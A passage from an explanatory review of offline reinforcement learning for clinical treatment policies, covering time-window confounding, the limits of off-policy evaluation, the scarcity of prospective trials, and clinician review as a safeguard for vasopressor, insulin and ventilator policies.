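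Averaging readings over time windows can make cause and effect appear reversed. In the real hospital records that the team examined, staff typically raised a patient's insulin about 14 minutes after a high glucose reading. A common procedure pairs the treatment in each window with the average readings from the previous window. If the high reading and the extra insulin fall in the same window, the reading appears to come after the insulin, as if the insulin had caused it. This happened to more than 70% of such pairs.

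Yan and colleagues also use four-hour windows, so their data may have the same fault. Frost and colleagues caution that their simulator has few measurements and random decision times, which may exaggerate the effect. But the simulated clinician acted on the same readings that the learner received, so the good estimates from the simulator don't show that the method works when real records omit information that doctors acted on.

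In the vasopressor example, off-policy evaluation would predict the same 14% mortality that misled the learner. A randomised trial would assign the doses by chance, so both groups would contain about the same number of patients with very low blood pressure. The trial would correctly find that the larger dose is better, with a death rate near 23%, compared with near 30% for the smaller dose.

### Trials and the clinician's role

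Few learned treatment policies have been tested prospectively on people. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Three tested a policy this way, for type 2 diabetes, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and incontinence after prostate surgery. Two used a simulator, and 45 relied on old records alone.

Yan and colleagues report no test of their sepsis policy on patients. Yousuf and colleagues also evaluated their policies only on records, but planned a study at hospitals in Germany, Spain and Poland. For type 1 diabetes, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (2022) named its reliance on a simulator as its main limitation. In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), Emerson, James and colleagues still considered such controllers unsuitable for real-world use and tested their own on three virtual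 patients.

Supporters of these policies can reply that a policy is unlikely to do much harm if it stays close to recorded practice and a clinician makes the final decision. Staying close does limit the harm. In the vasopressor example, giving everyone the smaller dose causes 47 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, while switching only a random tenth of the patients on the larger dose would cause about five.

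But staying close to the records protects patients only if the records are reliable. The insulin policies that ended almost every run early were trained purely by imitation, on averaged data. Yousuf and colleagues also warn that a policy may recommend unsafe settings if clinicians used them in the past. They cite evidence that clinicians worldwide often fail to follow guidelines for protecting the lungs.

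Emerson and colleagues propose a controller that lets patients adjust their treatment. A penalty on the squared difference in dose keeps it close to an earlier policy, trained to reduce glucose risk, rather than to the records. However, the penalty sets no maximum on that difference. If the estimated value rises by $k$ for each extra unit of insulin, the best dose is $\lambda k/2$ above the earlier policy's dose, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the patient's preference, so doubling $\lambda$ doubles the difference.

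A clinician can catch mistakes that come from missing data by looking at the patient, but how much this protects patients depends on how often the clinician recognises and rejects bad advice. If clinicians in the vasopressor example always refused the smaller dose for patients with very low blood pressure who would otherwise have received the larger one, the policy would cause two extra deaths instead of 47. If they refused only half the time, it would cause about 25.

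Yousuf and colleagues leave full responsibility with the physician but acknowledge that recommendations may bias decisions. They hope the system will help when staff are overworked, which is when clinicians have the least time to check its advice. An automatic insulin pump adjusts doses without a clinician approving each change, so physician review hardly applies to it as a safeguard. For a ventilator or a vasopressor, a trial would have to test the policy and the clinicians together and record which recommendations the clinicians followed.
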